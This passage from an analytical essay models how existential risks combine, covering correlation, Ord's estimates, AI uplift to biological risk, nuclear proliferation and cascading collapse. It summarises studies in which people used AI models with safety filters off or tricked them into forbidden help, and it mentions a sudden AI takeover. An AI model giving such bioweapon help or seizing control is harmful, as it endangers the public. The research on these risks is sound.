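The range is narrow for two reasons. When every risk is small, the overlaps under independence are tiny, so the total is already close to the sum and can rise very little. When one risk dominates, the total can't fall far. Without a dominant risk, the range is wider. Twenty technologies at 1% each give a total of 18.2% if independent, and anything from 1% to 20% otherwise. Suppose they were dangerous only during one kind of crisis, which had a 10% chance of happening, and each technology then had an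 independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each would still pose a 1% risk overall, but the total would be only 8.8%. A future with many world-ending technologies that each pose a small risk, which is roughly what premise 3 predicts, is therefore more sensitive to premise 5 than a world with one main danger.

Even a narrow range widens over many centuries. If the four risks in the example recurred every century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be 14% with independent risks, 35% with the greatest possible overlap and 12% with none. After a hundred centuries it would be about 1 in 38,000 even in the most favourable of these cases. The calculation also makes the separate assumption that each century is independent of the one before. As long as one substantial risk keeps recurring, dependence between technologies can postpone catastrophe but cannot prevent it, so Premise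 5 matters less to the conclusion than it first appears.

### When the risks are large and unknown

Independence can matter enormously when the individual risks are large. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on the survival prospects of civilizations, considers *N* independent threats and starts from ignorance about each. The fraction of civilizations that survive a given threat could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The average is one half, and multiplying *N* independent halves gives a chance of survival of

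$$2^{-N}$$

before the paper brings in any other evidence. With ten threats, that is about 0.1%.

Much of this pessimism comes from treating the ten unknown fractions as unrelated. If some general trait, such as good government, determines how well a civilization copes with every threat, the same unknown fraction *f* applies to all of them. The chance of surviving all *N* threats is then the average of *f* to the power *N*, which is 1/(*N* + 1). For ten threats that is 9%, about ninety times as high as with unrelated fractions, even though each threat on its own looks as dangerous as before.

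Real forecasts may have some of this structure, since the tournament's participants tended to worry about all the dangers or none. If a forecaster's doubts about several dangers all stem from one doubt about human competence, multiplying the separate survival chances overstates the total risk. The result in *Universal Doomsday* also depends on how one counts the dangers. Splitting "war" into "nuclear war" and "biological war" halves the calculated chance of survival, even though the dangers are the same.

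### Ord's total

Multiplying the survival chances for every row of Ord's table, and for natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes (about 1 in 10,000), then subtracting the result from 1, gives a combined risk of 17.8%. That is about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to his one in six. Adding the risks instead gives 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3, which would round to one in five. His total is therefore consistent with independent risks or with moderate overlap between them. His entries are too heavily rounded to distinguish the two.

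*A critique of The Precipice*, written by a team that spent seven weeks looking for faults in the book's sixth chapter, found its mathematics of combined risk very solid. The team was much less confident in the numbers that go into it, and errors in those numbers can change the total more than assumptions about dependence can. If Ord's figure for AI alone were wrong by the factor of three that he allows for, the total could be anywhere from 12% to 36%, whereas changing the assumption about dependence can only move it between 10% and 19%.

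The superforecasters' median forecasts in the tournament for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural pathogens add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. The experts' four medians add up to about 4.6%, against a total of 6%. By the same limits, a total can't exceed the sum of its parts, however the risks depend on one another. Either the forecasters expected a good deal of danger from other causes, or the medians, which may come from different people, are inconsistent.

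### Common causes

In *The Precipice*, Ord thinks one should "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", meaning that two catastrophes tend to threaten in the same futures. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical reading notes, lists this judgment among those that need more support. According to the notes, Ord recommends that people setting priorities start by assuming independence, then check what changes if the risks are perfectly correlated, and again if they exclude one another as far as possible. The notes also raise the question of whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. Probably nobody can at present, but Ord's check doesn't require an estimate because it covers the whole range.

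War between great powers is the clearest common cause. It could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, revive biological weapons programmes and push governments to deploy AI before it was safe. Ord attributes most of the existential risk of the twentieth century to the threat of such a war. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put its contribution over the next hundred years at more than a percentage point. His reasoning, given in his book, is that he would lower his total estimate of one in six by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, if he knew that the great powers would stay at peace.

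That is about seventeen times his 0.1% figure for nuclear war. So even if all the nuclear risk came from great-power war, at least 1.6 of the 1.7 percentage points would have to come through other dangers, presumably AI and engineered pathogens. War's effects are spread over several rows of his table, so a reader going line by line would not see it as one of the larger dangers.

Weak institutions are another common cause. A government that cannot inspect laboratories well may be no better at inspecting AI companies, and states that distrust each other will struggle to agree about either. Ord said in 2024 that he had entered the Covid-19 pandemic with great respect for the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that neither had lived up to it. He had also expected an obvious danger to unite people, but after a few months they divided along the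 usual national and political lines. Such failings would hamper the response to almost any catastrophe, though one pandemic is thin evidence about how institutions would handle a different kind of threat.

Technology can also create common causes of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions all rely on the same AI models or computing infrastructure, their failures may no longer be isolated. A single serious fault could then affect banks, hospitals and power companies together, where previously each had its own small, separate chance of one.

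A small model shows what a common cause does to the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century. Each of two technologies has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if there is peace, and a 21% chance if there is war. Averaged over war and peace, each poses a 5% risk. Someone who treated the risks as independent would calculate a total of 9.75%. The true total is 9.1%:

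$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.99^2) + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.79^2) \approx 0.091$$

For fixed individual risks, correlation slightly lowers the total risk, though many people expect the opposite. The catastrophes are more likely to happen in the same futures, which leaves more futures without any. War still increases the total, because it is the reason the individual risks are as high as 5%. Guaranteed peace would cut the total to 2%.

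### Catastrophes that rule each other out

Some pairs of risks may be negatively correlated, meaning that one is less likely if the other occurs. The usual mechanism is a disaster that halts technological development. Ord got his 10% estimate for AI risk by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories and power grids would greatly reduce the first probability.

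When the risks are small, the possibility that one catastrophe would prevent another has little effect on the total. If war had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and AI a 10% chance, the combined risk would be 10.9% if the two were independent and 11% if they could never happen in the same future. The protection may also be temporary. Survivors of a war who rebuilt their industries would eventually be able to build advanced AI again, so the risk would have moved to a later century.

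### What to reduce first

The value of removing a risk depends on which other risks remain. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers this century, one of 10% and one of 90%. The total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% danger lowers the total by only one percentage point, to 90%, because the larger danger would probably have ended humanity anyway. Removing the 90% danger lowers the total by 81 points, to 10%, which is 81 times the reduction from removing a danger one-ninth as large.

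If the risks are independent, removing risk *i* lowers the total risk by *p*ᵢ multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. Dependence between the risks changes this amount, as the two extreme cases show.

| How the 10% and 90% dangers are related | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% danger | Gain from removing the 90% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
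| The smaller strikes only where the larger does | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
| They never strike in the same future | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |

Working on the larger danger is worthwhile in every row, but the value of working on the smaller one ranges from zero to its full 10 points.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, used this effect to derive a rule for dividing money among risks. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a given risk and *a* the amount each unit of money adds to that chance. Overall survival is the product of all the *s* values, so a unit spent on one risk raises overall survival by a proportion *a*/*s*. The best plan puts money where *s*/*a* is lowest until that ratio matches the next lowest, then divides the rest so that the ratios stay equal. Other things being equal, the most money should go to the risk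 humanity is least likely to survive. For instance, if the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, overall survival is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases overall survival to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%.

Most people do not see this. In the experiments, 2,072 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers. On average they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the dangers with the lowest chance of survival. They did no better when Elga and colleagues described the problem in terms of survival, or told them how much the full budget would multiply each survival chance. The participants were members of the public rather than policymakers, and every dollar spent on a given danger bought the same improvement. Real spending usually has diminishing returns, which would make an even split less of a mistake.

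The effect matters less in practice when the risks are smaller. In a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that one of the study's examples gives humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival, and that when each risk is below about 10% one can just add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed, and noted that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. In Elga's figures, if the chances of surviving two risks are 80% and 99%, a small increase in the lower chance is worth about 24% more than an equal increase in the higher one. If the chances are 90% and 99%, it is worth 10% more.

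Ord's estimates fall in this mild range. Eliminating the risk from AI would lower his total from 17.8% to 8.7%, and eliminating engineered pandemics would lower it to 15.0%. AI's risk is three times that of engineered pandemics, and removing it would lower the total by 3.2 times as much. Someone choosing between the two could ignore the effect and focus on cost, which is far more uncertain.

Competing risks do complicate another of Ord's rules, that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he gives no justification for the rule, and that it is only a conjecture in the article it appears to come from. "Contribution" is also ambiguous. In the example of 10% and 90%, the total risk is 91%. Removing only the 10% danger lowers the total by 1 percentage point,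 and removing only the 90% danger lowers it by 81, which adds up to 82. The other 9 points are the chance that both dangers would strike, which can be eliminated only by removing both.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that high overall risk makes it less valuable to reduce any part of it, because humanity may well perish from something else. The effect within one century is a simple example, since a pessimist who puts the total risk at 91% has a strong reason to work on the main danger but hardly any reason to work on a minor one.

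In the earlier model of war and two technologies, correlation barely changed the total risk, but it made preventing war the most worthwhile option. Making one technology completely safe would lower the total from 9.1% to 5%. Preventing the war would lower it to 2%, even though neither technology would be any safer in peacetime.

### Occurring together and causing one another

The advice to prevent war assumes that war causes the danger. If deep hostility between states instead caused both war and the reckless use of technology, the correlation and the total risk would be the same, but a ceasefire that left the hostility in place would reduce the danger much less. Knowing how often catastrophes would coincide is therefore enough to calculate the total risk, but choosing a policy also requires knowing why they would coincide.

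*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that books such as *The Precipice*, and the fellowships and programmes built on similar ideas, treat risks as nearly independent and sort them into separate causes such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. This criticism has limited force against the totals, because the bounds hold however the causes are related. It has more force against the sorting, because an AI system that helped someone release an engineered pathogen would belong under two headings. Counting it under both would create an overlap that the independence formula badly underestimates, and counting it under neither would omit the risk.

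Causal connections can also create dangers that a list of single technologies would miss. In *Combination existential risks*, Brennan (2019) observes that other animals often go extinct from several causes, and considers how events might jointly end humanity. Several pressures might reduce the population together, one event might make people vulnerable to another, or extinction might require two events that are each survivable alone. A nuclear war followed by a pandemic is a typical example.

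When only a combination of disasters would end the world, positive correlation between them raises the risk instead of lowering it. Take two disasters, each with a 10% chance of happening this century, and suppose humanity could survive either one but not both. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If they always come together, it is 10%, and if each prevents the other, it is zero. Assuming independence hardly mattered when any one of four technologies could end the world by itself, but here the risk is ten times higher if the disasters always come together than if they are independent. The sum of the individual existential risks is also no longer an upper limit on the total, because each disaster alone would add zero to that sum.

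## How one technology changes the risk from another

One dangerous technology can change the risk from another in three ways. It can make the other easier to misuse, as when an AI system helps someone grow a virus. It can weaken control over the other, as when it helps a government hide a nuclear weapons programme. And if it causes a disaster that humanity survives, the survivors may be less able to cope with whatever comes next. The hazard rate of one technology therefore depends on what happens with another, so progress in AI alone can make a sound estimate of biological risk out of date.

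### What AI adds to biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. If those yearly rates lasted ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

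Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk was 1.5% all along, though people who think an ability is years away may also imagine other advances by then and raise their estimate for that reason.

The institute also asked experts how much safeguards could reduce the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median estimate of the yearly risk in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and stopped users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate leaves out models that anyone can download, whose users can remove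 the safeguards.

The experts had to guess how much an AI model that scores well on tests would help a person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

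So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and 69% of its members kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

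Novices do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices using AI scored 28% on the virology test, while individual experts averaged 22%. Recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, about twice as high as the novices using AI.

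Part of the reason may be that laboratory biology takes hands-on skill, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the virology test, and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that bad advice was common, in an analysis that Homeland Security News Wire listed in November 2026. Better models should give less bad advice, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial, but users would still have to practise sterile technique themselves.

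Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's outcome. The median guess was that 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They clearly thought that laboratory skill matters, but that a capable novice would still face many other obstacles to causing an epidemic.

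In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera points out that if an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance, so help with a few steps leaves success very unlikely. That is right for any one attacker, but improvements to several steps also multiply. If AI raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of success would go from 0.8% to 4.6%, almost six times as high. A single attacker would still probably fail, but a world with many attackers would be considerably more dangerous. The figures also assume only one attempt at each step, and an attacker with time can often try again.

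None of these studies estimates existential risk. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far less deadly than even the 1918 influenza. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models lone attackers and finds that AI might raise the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If a fixed fraction of epidemics ended humanity, a fivefold increase in epidemics would raise the existential risk from them fivefold. But nobody knows that fraction, and helping beginners make influenza may barely raise the chance of the worst epidemics.

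AI that designs new pathogens could matter more there, because it might help experts make something worse than nature has produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes the first virus whose whole genome came from a generative AI model. The virus infects bacteria, not people. One study the review cites judged 23% of the best biological AI tools to have high potential for misuse, and found that most of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

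AI can make chemical attacks easier and deadlier. With trivial changes, researchers turned software meant to steer drug designers away from toxic molecules into a tool for finding them. But even a more poisonous molecule does not reproduce, so AI does not put all of humanity within reach of a chemical attack.

### Help for defenders

The same tools can strengthen defences, and whether they do so fast enough bears on premise 4. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats AI for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs as probably a key protection, because the safeguards on models are imperfect. It also lists screening DNA orders among the safeguards under development, and notes that synthetic DNA is likely the most straightforward way to make a modified pathogen. In November 2026 the United States announced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity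 Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in company commitments, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician John Sotos (2021) doubts that defence can keep up. He observes that a microbe can spread widely before anyone deploys a countermeasure, that breaking a living body is easier than repairing it, and that an attacker can choose one weapon while a defender must prepare for all of them. A vaccine must also be safe, a constraint the attacker doesn't face. These problems apply most to defences designed for a particular disease, and much less to clean indoor air.

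*International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberattacks, and says this will depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step both in exploiting it and in fixing it. But a hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before relying on it, while an attacker can use one that works only half the time, so equal access to AI may not benefit both sides equally. Defenders have more money, many more people and the law on their side, but they have to use these advantages before an attack.

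### Would a superintelligence add much?

Sotos uses the danger from biology to argue that people worry too much about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An AI system can hurt people only through something else, such as a weapon, a laboratory or a persuasive message. People already control the means of ending civilization, so a hostile superintelligence would at first be only one more actor able to use them.

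He puts this into numbers with the model of spreading access that he developed in earlier work. Suppose *N* people could each end civilization, and each has the same small yearly probability *P* of doing so. If they act independently, the time by which civilization has a 50% chance of having ended is approximately

$$\frac{\ln 2}{N \times P}$$

If 3,000 molecular biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a world-ending catastrophe, the cumulative risk would reach 50% in 231 years. Adding one more such biologist would shorten that time by 28 days. If there were already 30,000, adding one more would shorten the time by less than seven hours.

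The result depends on the assumption that a superintelligence is no more likely to end civilization than an average biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which is as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He responds that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilization is closer and more probable than software that would try to kill everyone. As a rough proxy, he suggests the 180,000 people who published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which would put the median at 3.8 years. In that world a murderous superintelligence would indeed change little, because civilization would probably end within a few years anyway.

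Sotos's conclusion therefore depends on his estimate of biological risk, which is very high. Three thousand people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, make a combined risk of 0.3% a year. The median expert in the 2025 survey gave the same figure for a much lower threshold, an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Sotos's figure is also more than seven times the yearly rate implied by the experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament for an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity. Those experts thought AI three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, and the superforecasters thought it 38 times as likely. On either group's figures, AI would contribute most of the combined risk from the two.

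Sotos also warns, in some tension with the rest of his paper, that specialised software far short of superintelligence will make biological weapons easier to build. AI would then increase the danger from other people as well as adding its own. If it made each of the 3,000 biologists five times as likely to succeed, the median would fall from 231 years to 46, even if no AI system ever acted against anyone. This is the better part of his argument, and a reason to worry about AI and biology together instead of choosing between them.

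### AI and the spread of nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and inspectors and intelligence agencies have made it hard for another to develop them in secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models what might happen if AI makes secret programmes easier to run and hide. In the model, the ability to conceal a programme starts with a score of 20, and the ability to detect one starts with 50. Concealment then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI and manufacturing tools. Detection rises in two steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have usually upgraded it only after a crisis.

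Write *λ*(*t*) for the yearly rate at which states start secret weapons programmes, and *q*(*t*) for the chance of detecting one, which falls as concealment gains on detection but never drops below 10%. The expected number of undetected programmes over *T* years, and the chance of at least one, are

$$R(T) = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,[1-q(t)]\,dt, \qquad P(T) = 1 - e^{-R(T)}$$

Allison and Herzog assume a base rate of 0.05 attempts a year to build nuclear weapons, equivalent to ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year. As a check, they count four secret nuclear programmes discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only programmes that were discovered.

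The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years. In the middle column of results, weak detection leads more states to attempt a programme, at up to four times the basic rate. The last column adds a crash effort to make larger and earlier detection upgrades, which the authors call a "moonshot".

| Progress of AI and related tools | Basic rate of attempts | More attempts when detection is weak | More attempts, with crash programme |
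|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (doubles in 3 years) | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive (doubles in 25 months) | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (doubles in 7 months) | 33% | 76% | 59% |

These are the chances that a state tries to build a weapon and nobody notices. The state would still have to finish the weapon, and somebody would have to use one to cause a catastrophe. Even the 76% chance might therefore raise the risk of nuclear war only slightly, and the model does not cover how an undetected programme would lead to an existential catastrophe.

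The highest figures also depend as much on politics as on technology. At the basic rate of attempts, with at least 10% of programmes caught, the ten-year chance cannot exceed 36%, however capable AI becomes. Higher figures require the assumption that more states will try. Allison and Herzog call their model a way to structure thinking and not a forecast, which is sensible, since nobody can measure concealment in points. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own formula it would reduce the expected number of undetected programmes by about 6%.

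The model's most encouraging result, the 0.3% in the top row, depends on ending the calculation at ten years. The crash programme raises detection to 82 points by the sixth year, well above concealment. But concealment keeps rising towards 120, and on the model's curve it passes 82 about four months after the decade ends. Without further upgrades, the crash programme only postpones the risk, because a defence against a continuing threat has to keep improving for as long as the threat does.

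Detection may well keep improving, since AI helps inspectors too. Satellites can pick up heat from reactors and enrichment plants, and software can search satellite images and trade and shipping records for signs of a hidden programme. The organisation that monitors nuclear testing already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. A weapons programme also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which AI advice can't supply and which usually takes visible plants to produce. Allison and Herzog worry that agencies adopt these detection methods slowly, while anyone hiding a programme can use the latest commercial tools at once.

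AI could also upset the control of existing weapons. Nuclear deterrence works only while each side believes that the other could strike back after an attack. In a 2018 report for RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered what would happen if AI became good at tracking mobile missiles and other hidden forces. A state that feared losing its weapons might build more of them, put them on higher alert or use them early in a crisis. Fear alone could lead it to do so, even if the tracking did not work. But better information could also calm a crisis by showing that no attack was under way, so it is uncertain whether AI would raise or lower the risk.

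### When one disaster follows another

A catastrophe that leaves many survivors can still raise the hazard rate for years. A large nuclear war would destroy hospitals, vaccine factories and the transport that carries food, so a disease that a healthy world could contain might spread unchecked. The war could also cause the outbreak. In 1918, crowded army camps and troopships helped spread influenza, and wartime censors kept bad news out of the papers.

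How much this matters depends on how long recovery takes. Historically, the chance that an epidemic killing more than 1% of humanity begins in a given year has been perhaps 0.3%. At that rate, the chance that one begins during a ten-year recovery is about 3%, and during a hundred-year recovery about 26%. These figures assume that the first disaster doesn't make the second more likely, so they are probably too low if the first disaster is a war. Food reserves and spare manufacturing capacity shorten the recovery, and so protect people against the next disaster, whatever it is.

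A disaster can cause a second one by interrupting the work that was preventing it. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a case in which countries cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the spraying has to continue. If a war or pandemic stopped it, decades of suppressed warming could arrive within a few years, when the survivors were least able to adapt. The spraying would reduce the risk from warming in normal times but worsen any disaster that interrupted it. Any safeguard that needs constant upkeep has this weakness to some degree, including the guarding of nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens.

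### Collapse without a world-ending technology

Premise 1 is about technologies that could each end the world. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thinks ordinary inventions might do it together. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society's systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

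A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. A modern one may depend on satellites, computer chips, distant servers and the companies behind them. If a system needs all *N* of its parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i)$$

The formula for combining the risks of independent catastrophes also applies to a system that fails if any one of its independent parts fails. If each part has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, a system with 100 parts has a 9.5% chance of failing that year, and one with 1,000 parts has a 63% chance.

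If each of the 1,000 parts had a backup that failed independently, and the system stopped only when a part and its backup failed in the same year, the system's chance of failing would be about 0.1%. But if a tenth of all failures disabled a part and its backup together, the chance would rise to about 10%. Manheim gives real examples of such hidden connections. After Japan's 2011 tsunami, carmakers that bought metallic paint from several suppliers learned that all the suppliers got their pigment from one factory. Companies have too little reason to fix the problem, because a firm can lose no more than its own value, however much its failure harms others.

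Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any one of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience.
2. Economic growth does not produce such plenty that resilience becomes easy to afford.
3. Fragility remains hard to spot, so that some failures come as a surprise.

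Advanced AI might overturn the second assumption or the third. It could make societies rich enough to keep spare capacity everywhere, and it could find weaknesses before they cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that AI could rewrite large amounts of software to make it more secure. AI could equally make the fragility worse if many institutions relied on the same few models and their staff forgot how to work without them.

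Manheim argues that worldwide collapse requires not only fragile parts but also that societies cannot go back to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up beyond what people can maintain, and that failures spread from system to system or share a cause. The second of these added conditions weakens the case for treating frequent breakdowns as evidence of coming collapse, because frequent small breakdowns show people where the weak points are. On Manheim's account, a long quiet period in which firms fixed small faults and kept adding connections would be more worrying.

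Even a complete collapse would be a global catastrophe, not an existential one, if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Manheim gives good reasons to think that a society could not quickly return to older methods: firms scrap old machines, and skills are lost when the people who have them die. These are weaker reasons to think that nobody could recover over several centuries. The hypothesis would also be much less plausible if critical services routinely passed tests in which operators cut off their main suppliers and kept the services running.

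In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument about AI alone. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but they also make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust public information find it harder to agree on how to respond to a cyberattack. Over time society becomes less resilient, until an event it would once have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

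Ongoing harm does not always build up indefinitely, because societies also repair damage. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage a year and institutions repair 10% of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 50 units, where repair equals new damage, so a society that would break down at 80 units never reaches that point. If the damage weakened the institutions until they repaired only 5% a year, the total would head towards 100, passing 80 on the way. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on something like this second case, in which the harms reduce the capacity for repair.

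It would therefore be much less plausible if evidence showed that societies recover from one kind of AI harm before the next arrives, that the harms seldom reinforce one another, or that badly damaged institutions usually regain their strength. Nobody has yet measured these rates well enough to know whether any of this is true. A rise in one harm, such as online fraud, cannot settle the matter without some measure of how quickly people adapt to it.

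## What happens when more people can use these technologies

According to premise 3, access to world-ending technologies spreads. If every person, group or state with access has some small chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk grows with their number, even if nobody invents anything new. How fast it grows depends on how many more gain access and how likely each of them is to cause a catastrophe.

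### Sotos's model

Sotos's calculation about 3,000 biologists comes from a model in his earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). There he writes *E* for the number of actors able to end civilization, and *P* is again each one's yearly chance of doing so. If the actors behave independently, the probability of surviving *y* years is

$$S(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

Setting this equal to one half gives the median used earlier, about 0.7/(*EP*). With 10,000 actors and a *P* of 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the median is about 700 years. The chance of catastrophe within the first ten years is 1%. A hundred actors with a *P* of 1 in 100,000 would give the same results, because only the product of the two numbers matters.

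Sotos also corrects for growth in *E*. If *L* is the median for a constant number of actors and *g* is the yearly growth rate, the median becomes

$$\frac{\ln(1+gL)}{g}$$

If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years shortens to a little over 190. The effect is even stronger when the starting risk is tiny. A median of a million years would shrink to about 920, though by then the number of actors would have grown 10,000-fold. Growth that lasts long enough would outweigh almost any favourable starting point, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the growth can last.

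Sotos offered the model as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many planets. In the model, the number of surviving civilizations halves with each median survival time, so after 80 of these periods only one in 10²⁴ would remain. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already argued that any species able to build spacecraft will almost immediately decode its own genetic chemistry, and will perish when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone. Both arguments work only if the danger persists in practically every civilization. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is weak evidence that it does, because there are many other possible explanations, including that life or intelligence rarely arises.

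### Counting the people who could do it

Sotos took his figure of 180,000 authors from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers. If each author had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilization, its median survival time would be about 39 years. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the median would be about 3,900 years.

Authorship is a weak proxy for the ability to do harm. Many authors are statisticians, doctors who supplied samples, or senior scientists who no longer work at the bench, and others study wheat or fruit flies. A person who can edit a mouse gene may not know how to grow a virus in quantity or keep it infectious outside a body, and a paper with twenty authors may describe work that none of them could repeat alone. Technicians, students and the staff of military laboratories may have the relevant skills but seldom publish, so many of them do not appear in PubMed.

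A bigger difficulty is that *E* is supposed to count people who could end civilization, and that number may now be zero, since nobody has shown how to make a pathogen that would do it. Sotos's model gives the risk if many biologists acquired this ability, but the PubMed count cannot show that they have it or soon will.

### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft, object that a constant number of actors is unrealistic and centre their model on exponential growth. They reason that more people can afford dangerous equipment as prices fall. Because wealth is unevenly distributed, halving the price of a tool might triple the number of people who can afford it. They conclude that the risk will go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

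Their main example starts with one actor who has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and is meant to double the number of actors every two years. If *n*(*t*) is the number of actors in year *t*, the chance of surviving *T* years is the product of the chances for the individual years:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-p)^{n(t)}$$

The draft includes this formula, but its graph and table use a different one:

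$$S(T) = (1-p)^{T \times n(T)}$$

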